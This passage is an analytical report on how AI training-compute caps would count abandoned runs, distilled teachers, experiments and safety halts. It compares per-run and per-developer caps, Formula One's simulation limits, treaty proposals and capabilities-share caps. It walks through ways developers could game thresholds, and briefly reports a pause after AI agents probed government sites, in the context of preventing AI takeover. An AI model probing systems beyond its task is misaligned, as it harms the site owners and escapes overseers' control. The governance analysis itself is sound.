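A developer may later build on a model it abandoned. If a new run starts from the 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model and adds 5 × 10²⁵, the Commission counts 8.2 × 10²⁵, because the old weights are part of the new model. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view that when a developer combines several models and trains the result further, all the computation belongs to one model. An abandoned run can therefore begin to count a year after it ended, so a regulator that excludes such runs would still need a record of them to add them back later.

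Some of this reuse is routine. At each stage of Llama 3's post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters. Several models that would be discarded in an ordinary sweep therefore contributed weights to the released one, so there is little reason to leave their compute out of the count.

Developers can also train a new model on an abandoned model's outputs without reusing its weights. Meta did something similar within the Llama 3 project, which had six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta generated data with the best models so far, typically sampling 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and keeping the best one.

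Llama 4 Behemoth is a larger example. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still training, and used it to teach the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released Maverick but not Behemoth. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token and Maverick uses 17 billion, so training Behemoth took about 17 times as much compute per token.

Because the Commission counts the compute used to generate the data but not to train the teacher, a trillion tokens from an abandoned 400-billion-parameter model would add only 8 × 10²³ FLOP to the new model's count. If the same developer continued training from the abandoned weights, it would have to add all 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train them, forty times as much. A developer near a limit therefore has a reason to use abandoned models as teachers. Counting abandoned runs when they happen would remove that reason, because the compute would already be counted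 whatever the developer did with the weights.

### Finished models that stay in-house

A developer may finish a model and decide not to release it because it costs too much to run, performs worse than expected in tests or is too dangerous. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026, for instance, has a lower pre-training loss than any model the company has released.

A cap meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system should count a finished but unreleased model like any other final run. Thieves can steal the model, and its developer can use it to write code, generate training data or run experiments. It is also the easiest kind of discarded work to count, because its size and the number of tokens it was trained on are already known. Leaving out models because the public can't use them makes more sense for duties that protect customers, and the EU AI Act's definition excludes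 models used for research before they go on the market.

### Keeping the best of several runs

Suppose a developer completes five runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases the best model. If only that model's run counts, the developer stays under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. If all five count, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁶, more than four times the cap. The Commission's guidelines don't settle which total applies, because the other four runs resemble both discarded synthetic samples, which count, and failed experiments, which don't.

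Choosing the best of the five runs probably lowers the loss less than spending their combined compute on a single run. By Hoffmann's formula from the previous section, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the best balance of model size and training text should reach a loss of about 1.80. A single run of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP should reach a loss about 0.024 lower. If the five results follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average beat the mean by 1.16 standard deviations. The best of five would therefore match the single large run only if the standard deviation were about 0.021, and runs that differ only in their random starting values usually finish much closer together than that.

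So picking the best of five near-identical runs doesn't produce a model as capable as one trained with five times the compute. The compute for a single run, 9 × 10²⁵, is a better measure of that model, but only the total, 4.5 × 10²⁶, correctly measures what the developer did. The gap in capability would be smaller if the five runs tried different designs, because their results would vary more. The developer would also learn which design to use next time.

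The developer can use less compute by sharing most of the training. It trains one model for 80% of the run, copies it five times and finishes each copy on different data. This takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the shared part and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for each copy, or 1.62 × 10²⁶ in total. If the developer averages the five copies, the Commission's rule on combined weights covers all of it. If it keeps only the best copy, it can argue that the other four were experiments and report 9 × 10²⁵. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the developer would have to choose one copy even if the average was better.

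### The refund problem

If discarded work counts against a cap, a developer that stops a run for safety reasons may not have enough compute left to train a replacement. Suppose a project has a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵. At 60% of the run, after 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model begins to behave dangerously. The developer has 4.6 × 10²⁵ left, which is enough to finish the dangerous model but only about half of what it needs to train another of the same size.

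Developers do halt training for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any work in which the models used tools. According to IANS, the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the pause was the second in three months.

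A pause doesn't by itself use up any allowance. The developer can save the model's state and resume later, losing only time. Compute is wasted if the developer decides it can't trust what the model has learned and goes back to an earlier state or starts over. No cap was in force when OpenAI stopped its runs, and it described the new security requirements as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research. A cap that didn't restore the allowance used on discarded training would add to that burden when a developer throws training away.

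Casper and colleagues propose exempting work done only to reduce risk, which would help a little. The exemption might cover monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. It wouldn't cover the 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent before the halt, because that training was meant to make the model more capable.

Refunding the compute used in discarded runs, though the obvious solution, would give developers a reason to label runs as failures. Even without refunds, some people suspected that OpenAI's training pause was a cover story. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes an online commenter who wondered whether other labs would start using safety pauses as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and adds that outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. With refunds, a developer that misreported why a run ended would gain compute as well as a better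 public explanation.

A partial refund is a compromise, but the same rate applies to honest and dishonest claims. The table shows the compute charged for the halted run and its replacement, and for the five full runs if the developer declares four of them failures.

| Share refunded | Run halted at 60%, then replaced | Five full runs, four declared failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
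| Half | 1.17 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| All | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Under the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the honest developer can train its replacement only if it is credited back at least 4.4 × 10²⁵ of the 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used, a little over 80%. At that rate, the five full runs would count as about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with full credit, four of them would not count at all.

A regulator could subtract an abandoned run's compute from the developer's total on condition that the developer deletes the weights under supervision. The developer could then no longer merge the model with others, resume training it or use it to teach another model. But inspectors would have to find every copy, including checkpoints saved during training, and K2's developers saved 360 of those. They would also have to deal with any data the model had already generated. Deletion can't remove what the researchers learned, so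 a developer that wanted only the best of five runs would willingly delete the other four. After a real safety halt, deletion could even do harm, because safety researchers need to study models that have behaved dangerously. A regulator could instead have an outside body hold the weights, so that researchers could examine the model but the developer couldn't train or use it.

For crashes and small rollbacks, a fixed allowance is simpler. A rule might let every run exceed its limit by 5% without explanation. For an 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, the allowance would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. ByteDance's 97% effective training time suggests that 5% would be enough for a well-run cluster, although Meta might have needed more in 2024. A developer with few crashes could use the allowance for extra training, but would gain at most 5%. The rule is therefore equivalent to counting every operation against a cap set 5%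 higher.

No such allowance would cover a run halted at 60%. For the company to get that compute back, someone outside it would have to confirm the danger after the halt. At OpenAI, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. They would have to stop the run without knowing whether the company would get its compute back.

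## How does the answer differ between a per-run cap and a per-developer cap?

A developer that halts a dangerous training run can start again with its full allowance under a per-run cap, but under a per-developer cap the compute it has already used still counts. Much of the dispute about experiments and failed runs therefore depends on which kind of cap applies. Experiments count toward a per-developer cap unless a rule exempts them. Under a per-run cap, they count only if a rule adds them to some run's total. If both caps are the same number, the per-developer cap can easily be several times stricter.

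### The two caps as formulas

Let *T* be the compute that an accounting rule charges to one model, meaning its own training plus anything the rule adds, such as generating its synthetic data. A developer that trains *n* models, small experimental ones included, complies with a per-run cap of *L* if:

max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) ≤ L

Under a per-run cap, only the largest total for any one model matters. A million experiments of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each would together use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but none of them would come near a per-run cap of that size. The only dispute is over which compute counts toward a model's total.

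For a per-developer cap, let *X* be the compute for each piece of work the developer does in a fixed period, whether that is a training run or a batch of data generation. With *m* pieces of work and a cap of *B*, the developer complies if:

X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ ≤ B

Every experiment now uses up some of the allowance, and the dispute moves to the exemptions.

If *L* and *B* are the same number, the per-developer cap is at least as strict for all the work done within one period, because a developer's total compute is never less than the compute used in its largest run. But if a regulator sets *B* high enough to leave room for ordinary research, the developer can put most of that allowance into a single very large run, which a lower per-run cap would have prevented.

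A per-developer cap also limits how fast a developer can use compute. An allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year is about what 8,000 H100 chips can perform running continuously at 40% utilisation. A developer could train the same model for three years and reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without exceeding the annual limit. A regulator that worries about both the pace of research and the size of the largest model would probably need a per-run cap as well as a per-developer cap.

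A per-developer cap does avoid some hard questions about which work belongs to which model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several such questions as reasons to regulate developers instead of models. In one of their cases, a company uses a large, regulated model to discover a better architecture, then trains a small model with that architecture. They ask whether the small model should be regulated because of where its design came from, even if it stays under the compute threshold, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. Under a per-developer cap nobody has to decide, because the search and the small run each count once toward the developer's total.

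A per-run cap is hard to apply to a model that keeps learning after release, because its training total may never be final. A per-developer cap doesn't depend on when training ends, but the regulator would still have to separate compute used for learning from compute used to serve customers, and the same chips might do both at once.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a company's yearly spending on R&D or compute as one possible trigger for regulatory duties. A company has much more reason to contest what counts toward a cap than what counts toward such a trigger, because a company just above a cap has to stop work, while one just above the trigger takes on some duties.

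### One developer's ledger

The following ledger is invented, with amounts in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final run uses 8 units, or 14% of the developer's compute for the year, which is within the range of 9.6% to 22.6% of spending that Epoch's researchers estimated for three real companies. The 14 units for unreleased models cover two models of 7 units each, and no single experiment uses more than 4 units.

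| Work during the year | Final run only | With synthetic data | Whole project | Whole developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Private synthetic data | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Abandoned run | | | 5 | 5 |
| Scaling experiments | | | 12 | 12 |
| Hyperparameter sweeps | | | 6 | 6 |
| Ablations | | | 9 | 9 |
| Unreleased models | | | | 14 |
| **Total** | **8** | **11** | **43** | **57** |

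Only the first total complies with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP (10 units). The second is roughly what the European Commission's rules would count, and the 3 units of synthetic data are enough to make the model illegal. The developer could comply by generating a third less data or shortening the final run. The third is closest to what Casper and colleagues would count, and no small adjustment would bring it under the cap.

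A per-developer cap would apply to the fourth total. To get from 57 units down to 10 with the same mix of work, the developer would have to shrink everything by a factor of 5.7. The final run would fall to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under half the compute for the 400-billion-parameter model. A developer that wanted a final run of the full 10 units with the same mix would need a yearly allowance of about 71 units. A reader therefore learns very little from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP without knowing whether it applies per run or per developer.

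A real developer would change how it divides compute between the final run and other work. If it kept the final run at 8 units, it would have 2 left for work that used to take 49. It could also cut the final run to 4 units and use 6 for everything else. Which is better depends on how much the experiments improve the final run, and there is too little evidence on that to say which split most developers would choose.

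### What a per-run cap encourages

The scaling experiments, sweeps and ablations in the ledger take 27 units. Under a per-run cap that leaves them out, the developer could double them to 54 and still comply. It would also have a reason to make each experiment larger, because a 9-unit trial predicts the behaviour of a 10-unit model better than a 1-unit trial does, and neither uses any of the final run's allowance.

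The cap also gives a developer a reason to divide one project into several runs. The developer could train separate models for code, science and conversation, use 9 units on each, and add software that sends each question to the right model. Customers would see one product, built with 27 units of training. Powerful systems already combine several models with other software, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. The developer could also stop a run at 9 units, call the result a finished model, and start a "new" run from its weights.

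A regulator can close the second route by adding up all the compute that went into a model's weights, as the Commission does. The first route is harder to close because no weights pass between the models. A rule could treat all the models in a product as one, but it would then have to define "product", and developers would have an interest in that definition too. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or whole "model families" as a possible answer to the related problem of near-identical models, but they leave the details to others.

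Gaming a compute threshold wastes time even when it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep their models just below any threshold, and expect regulators, knowing this, to investigate how the companies train them. They think this would take up a lot of both sides' time without a matching gain in safety. They also expect US states to answer the counting questions differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

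### What a per-developer cap encourages

Under a per-developer cap, each experiment uses compute that would otherwise be available for the final run. This should lead researchers to drop experiments they don't expect to learn much from, but they might also drop careful ones, such as rehearsals.

Suppose a rehearsal takes 0.4 units, and a fault that would force the developer to discard the full run would typically appear 60% of the way through, after 4.8 units. The rehearsal then saves allowance on average if it reduces the chance of that failure by more than 0.4 ÷ 4.8, or about 8 percentage points. This break-even point doesn't depend on how strict the cap is, because the rehearsal and the failed run use the same allowance. But if the rule restores the allowance used by failed runs and not by rehearsals, it creates a bad incentive, because skipping the rehearsal would always save allowance.

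A per-developer cap is more likely to discourage experiments that improve safety than experiments that save compute. A developer might train a few small models to see whether a new kind of reinforcement learning teaches them to deceive their users. The result may be valuable, but it doesn't save any compute, so the developer would have to give up some other training to get it. An exemption for safety work would help, but it would lead to disputes over which experiments qualify.

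A per-developer cap also favours companies that can copy. With an allowance of 10 units, split as in the ledger, a company that does its own research has 1.4 units for its final run. A follower that learned the best settings from papers, former employees or a rival's model might need only 3 units for everything else, leaving 7 for its final run. The evidence on whether followers need fewer experiments is inconclusive, but a cap would make copying more valuable. A regulator could count the compute behind any model outputs a developer obtains from a competitor against that developer's allowance, but it could hardly do the same for what the developer learns from reading a paper.

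### Small runs and company boundaries

A per-developer cap would be easier to run if it ignored small runs. If the minimum were 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett works, would begin monitoring, the cap would still count 99% of the compute in a scaling experiment that goes up to 10 billion parameters, because the largest run is above the minimum. But it would count none of the compute in a sweep of 1-billion-parameter models, however many runs the sweep contained.

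The developer could exploit this by splitting the ledger's 6 units of sweeps into a little over 6,000 runs, each just below the minimum. One remedy is to exempt small runs only up to a fixed share of the allowance, perhaps 5%, but somebody would then have to count them, at least roughly.

The cap also needs a rule on who counts as one developer. Six subsidiaries with allowances of 10 units each could together do all the work in the ledger, including the final run, without any of them exceeding its allowance. Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership, to prevent companies from dividing up a model's development. Their definition would cover the subsidiaries if they had an agreement to work together. It would be less certain to cover a nominally independent laboratory that ran the experiments its largest investor needed without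 a formal agreement. Casper and colleagues add that crowdsourced projects, and those that train one model across many organisations, would need more detailed standards.

Pooled ownership solves the problem of splitting but raises the question of how to treat mergers. If the new company keeps both allowances, a rich developer can buy small laboratories for their compute rights. If it keeps only one, the merger halves the compute it may use for research. Regulators could let it keep both for a year or two and then reduce them to one. They would also have to consider new companies, because each new allowance raises the industry's total. A per-run cap avoids both difficulties because it applies regardless of who owns the run.

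### Formula One's cap on simulations

Motor racing has a working cap of this kind on exploratory computation. Formula One teams develop the shape of their cars in wind tunnels and in computer simulations of airflow. The FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026), issued by the sport's governing body, limit both for each team in each of six periods a year. The standard allowance per period is 2,000 new car shapes and 6 million "allocation unit hours" of computation. The FIA calculates the second quantity from the hardware:

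unit hours = processor cores × seconds of solving × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 3,600

A simulation on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for an hour therefore uses 3,000 unit hours. A team that used both allowances in full would also average 3,000 unit hours per shape.

Failed simulations count against the cap. The measured time includes all the time the program spends solving the equations, even while processors are exchanging messages, and the rules contain no exemption for a simulation that crashes or produces nonsense. For wind tunnels, however, the FIA may grant extra time at its discretion if a team can demonstrate that its tunnel failed.

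Having separate limits on computation and shapes slightly reduces the effect on simulations. If a team reruns a failed simulation with different solver settings, the computation counts again but the shape doesn't. The team can also keep working on the same shape in the next period without the shape counting twice.

The FIA has encountered most of the evasions an AI regulator would expect. Its limits cover a team's associates and contractors, and any outside body that does the work for its own purposes and then gives the team the results, which is wider than a test based on formal partnership. Teams may not pool their data, because only the team that acquired the results under its own allowance may have them. A model that contains parts of two cars counts as two shapes. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from later periods, so one that makes 325 wind tunnel runs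 against a limit of 320 gets 270 next time.

There are exemptions for improving the simulation methods themselves, but the team must use a shape it first simulated more than 30 months ago or one that the FIA supplies. This makes sense in racing because the FIA is limiting work on the car, and an old shape reveals little about the new one. A similar exemption would work badly for AI, because an improved training method found on an old model can make the next model more capable. Exempting such work would leave out much of the work a research cap is meant to limit.

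The allowance also depends on results. The champion gets 70% of the standard amount, and the share rises by five points for each place down the table, to 115% for teams in tenth or below and for new entrants. RacingNews365 reports that McLaren, the 2025 champion, started 2026 with 1,400 simulations per period, while Red Bull, which finished third, had 1,600. The allowances change twice a year, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*, and Haas gained 200 simulations by falling from sixth place to eighth. The sliding scale is meant to bring the teams closer together. An AI regulator could copy it to slow the leader, but this would help the followers catch up, which is an odd aim for a safety rule unless the followers are more careful than the leader.

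Formula One's cap may be more useful in one respect, which is that it covers only exploration. Racing the car uses none of a team's allowance, so experiments compete for it only with one another. The AI equivalent would be two limits, for instance 10 units for any single run and 30 a year for all experiments together. The developer in the ledger could then keep its final run of 8 units, but if the abandoned run counted towards the 30, it would have to choose among its experiments. Once it had used up the 30, it would gain by presenting further experiments as final runs, so the regulator would have to be able to tell the two apart.

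The FIA also has advantages that no AI regulator has. Teams need its permission to race, they must declare the computers they use, and the simulations must run on ordinary processors until at least 2028. A faster car is of little use to a team that isn't allowed to race it, whereas a company that secretly broke a compute cap would have a more capable model to sell or use.

### Which unit the international proposals use

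International proposals mostly cap individual runs or models. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), presented a draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The more recent proposals in the table set numerical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals lists limits on training, post-training and processing speed, but none on a developer's total compute per year.

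*A Narrow Path* is a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for halting progress towards AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

| Proposal | What the limit applies to | Strict training limit | What else restricts research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Each training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Research bans, a list of approved techniques, monitoring of all but small clusters |
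| *A Narrow Path* | Each training run | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ FLOP, limits on processing speed |
| Aguirre | Each model, with the computation that fed into it | 10²⁷ FLOP | An international agency may lower the limit |

MIRI's draft comes closest to counting experiments. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and it explicitly includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". This could mean that the whole search is one training run, or that each model in it is a separate run. A sweep of a hundred 1-billion-parameter models uses 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in total, so under the first reading it needs approval, because monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP. Under the second reading, none of the models needs approval, because each uses only about one-eightieth of that amount. The phrase "large-scale" suggests the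 first reading, but "an AI's parameters" suggests the second.

On either reading, the draft's training article doesn't combine the compute from a developer's separate runs. Countries may allow any number of runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight, though the draft limits research in other ways.

The first is hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. A developer with one such cluster could complete fifty runs a year just below the monitored level without needing approval.

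For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. The list matters more for research than the FLOP limit does, because a developer may train a medium-sized model by known methods but can't use a run of that size to test a new method.

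The draft also restricts research directly. An international body would classify some work as "controlled", meaning monitored, and some as prohibited. The restrictions cover improvements to general-purpose training methods that would significantly raise capabilities or drastically cut the compute needed. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. So an experiment could be small enough to comply with the compute rules and still be illegal because of what the researcher hoped to find out.

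The draft bans research because better algorithms would otherwise undermine its compute limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, had already concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Half of his catalogue needed no more than about as much compute as GPT-2, which a 16-chip cluster could supply in less than a day.

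The ban would be intrusive because governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. According to the draft, the top AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow, but a handful of people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to find.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, sets a much higher training limit, 10²⁷ FLOP. It also limits the speed of each computing cluster, which may restrict experiments more than the training limit does. Koopmanschap and Barten give the speed limit as 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that speed can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so it would need more than three years to reach the training limit. Experiments and the final run share the cluster's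 capacity, so for a developer with only one cluster the speed limit works like a per-developer cap. A developer with several clusters could have several times as much compute, unless the rule added them together.

Aguirre, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines a model's training compute through what he calls its compute causal graph, which contains every computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed the model. It includes data preparation and, for a distilled model, the training of the teacher, which the Commission leaves out. The graph stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. Aguirre concludes that if a developer trains several models and discards many "trials" based on human judgement, the trials don't count.

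In the ledger, that would leave the final run, the synthetic data and the training of the model that produced the data. But if software picked the learning rate from the sweep with no person involved, the sweep seems to belong in the graph by Aguirre's definition, because a different result would have produced a different model. If software had also acted on the scaling experiments and ablations, the total would rise from 11 units to 38, before adding the training of the model that produced the data. The increase makes no difference under a limit of 100 units, but it could push the total over a lower one.

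Aguirre's appendices contain no research ban, but they would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, and it might well do so. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP within three years to hold capability steady, which would make the ledger's final run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP illegal. Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but it applies to running a model, so unlike the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* it doesn't restrict how fast a developer can experiment.

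Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies less on a per-run cap. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development. Instead of having experiments charged against an allowance, companies would have to do their research in the open so that both governments could stop work that looked dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a commentary on the plan, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models but expresses uncertainty about Plan A's way of achieving it.

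Publishing better algorithms helps everyone who has chips, including anyone hiding them. According to backslashN, the plan assumes this is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use the algorithms dangerously. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP casts doubt on that assumption, because 8,000 hidden H100s could perform that much computation in a year. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that the first version of Claude Fable took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that matching it with the improved methods of 2026 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

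The same group later proposed rules that one country could adopt alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would set limits as shares of a company's compute, so the limits would apply to the whole company and every experiment would count.

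## How would a cap on all of a developer's capabilities research work?

A cap on capabilities research limits how much of a company's compute goes into making its models better, whether or not the work is part of a final training run. Scaling experiments, sweeps and failed runs all count. Nobody has to decide which model they belong to, but the regulator does have to separate capabilities research from everything else the company does with its chips. Safety research is the hardest to classify, because much of it also makes models more useful.

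Proposals to cap a developer's capabilities research come from a debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. In November, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project published a plan for measuring and capping capabilities research at individual companies.

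### From logged jobs to published shares

Larsen and Dean want each AI company to keep a database of everything its chips do. For a research job, the entry would give the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and datasets. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and link to any jobs or agents that the job started. These links would help with sweeps, since an agent can launch hundreds of small runs from one instruction. For inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers, the entry would give the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training.

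Chips differ in speed, so the company would convert its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If it rated a newer chip at 2.5 H100s, a job that took 96,000 hours on the newer chip would count as 240,000 hours. AI classifiers and employees would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware sat idle. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

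| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output feeding back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, which includes customer use that feeds back into training, falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the company could earn more revenue while doing less research. These percentages are illustrative, though Anthropic's IPO filing shows a similar tilt towards R&D.

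The company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, perhaps every two weeks, in what Larsen and Dean call a verified compute allocation disclosure. Each disclosure would include the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. An outside auditor would check each disclosure. Larsen and Dean propose first including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them somewhere with more legal liability, such as the company's financial reports.

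The cap is a rule that keeps the capabilities share below a fixed percentage. It is additional to disclosure, which does not limit that share by itself. A company could adopt the cap voluntarily, or a government could impose it.

### What counts by default

Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. They include experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI models inside the company for any of these purposes. They exclude R&D only if its effect on capabilities is minimal.

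Under a cap on all of a developer's capabilities research, every run in a hyperparameter sweep counts, including the losing ones. So does all the compute used to generate a batch of synthetic data, even if the company keeps only a tenth of the data. It doesn't matter, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a person, an agent or nobody applies the lessons from this work to a particular model.

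Whether failed runs count is slightly less clear, because a company could argue that a run had no positive effect on capabilities if it broke down and nobody learned anything from it. But the proposed log records a job's code and data, not whether the job succeeded, so anyone classifying it from the log would have to go by its purpose. After a hardware crash, the repeated steps would count too, while the time chips spent out of service would be classified as idle compute.

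The definition also covers much of the company's own use of AI models, including coding agents that write training code and the attempts models produce during reinforcement learning. Tests of whether a new training method works would count as part of the experiment, but tests for dangerous behaviour might not.

All 57 units of work in the previous section's ledger would probably count (one unit is 10²⁵ FLOP). If those units were 64% of the developer's total compute use, the total would be 89 units, and a 15% cap would allow 13.4. If the developer kept its final run at 8 units, it would have 5.4 left for the other work, which used to take 49. Compute for the company's coding agents, which the ledger omits, would also have to fit within the 13.4 units.

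Experiments would use up a larger share of a cap measured in chip-hours than of one measured in FLOP, because small runs are often less efficient than final runs. An hour counts the same whether the chip runs at 40% utilisation or 4%, so a poorly optimised experiment uses as much of the allowance as an efficient one of the same length. Researchers would therefore have a reason to speed up their small runs. Some of the reduction in chip-hours would then come from better efficiency rather than fewer operations.

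The cap's effect also depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the 15% cap applies to every fortnight separately. It can use at most 15,000 chips for capabilities work at a time. Training the 400-billion-parameter model, which takes roughly nine weeks on 16,384 chips, would then take about ten, and all capabilities experiments would have to stop until it finished. If the cap applied to the average over a year, the company could use all 100,000 chips for capabilities work for nearly eight weeks and then do none until the next year. Fortnightly disclosures would at least show that this was happening.

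### How much would a 15% cap slow research?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The company in their example would exceed that cap, since it spends 19% of its compute on capabilities R&D after the change. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something longer-lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement.

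The result depends on how much research slows when compute is scarce, and other models give a rough idea of that. Tadepalli's formula, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt, gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute an exponent of 0.45. Cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% leaves capabilities research with 23% of its former compute. With labour unchanged, progress would fall to 0.23^0.45, or about 52% of its former speed.

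*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as an equally capable rival does research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same relationship, a company with 23% of its former compute would do research at a little under half its former speed.

If AI agents did much of the research, however, the cap would also reduce labour, because the compute that runs the agents falls under the same cap. In the extreme case where agents do all the research and their labour shrinks in proportion to their compute, the formula gives 23% of the former speed. The cap would therefore become more effective as companies automated their research, provided it covered the agents.

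### A share of a growing total

A percentage cap doesn't hold research at a fixed level, because the allowance grows with the company. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. In the following example, a company's total compute grows at that rate from a starting value of 100:

| | Total compute | Capabilities share | Capabilities compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the cap | 100 | 64% | 64 |
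| When the cap starts | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| One year later | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Two years later | 1,600 | 15% | 240 |

Capabilities compute returns to its old level after 12 to 13 months. The company then expands its research as fast as before, but stays about a year behind where it would have been. Larsen and Dean estimate a similar delay, but the match may be a coincidence, since this calculation considers only the amount of compute. For a company whose compute only doubled each year, the return would take about two years.

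The company can also raise its allowance by buying hardware for other purposes. Under a 15% cap, each extra chip for research requires between five and six more chips for other purposes. The company can afford these if customers pay to use them, and it is cheaper still if the chips can sit unused. Larsen and Dean's example includes idle hardware in the total. If a rule did the same, a company could raise its research allowance by buying chips it never uses, so it might be better to calculate the cap as a share of the compute in use.

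An absolute limit, such as 15 units a year, would avoid this growth. Lifland and colleagues mention absolute limits as an option, but their own proposal uses percentages. They also object that any constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and safety research can draw on more capable AI systems.

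### Which work is capabilities work?

The cap needs a definition of the activities it covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for that definition. Restricting compute for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so after companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the restriction. The rules should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

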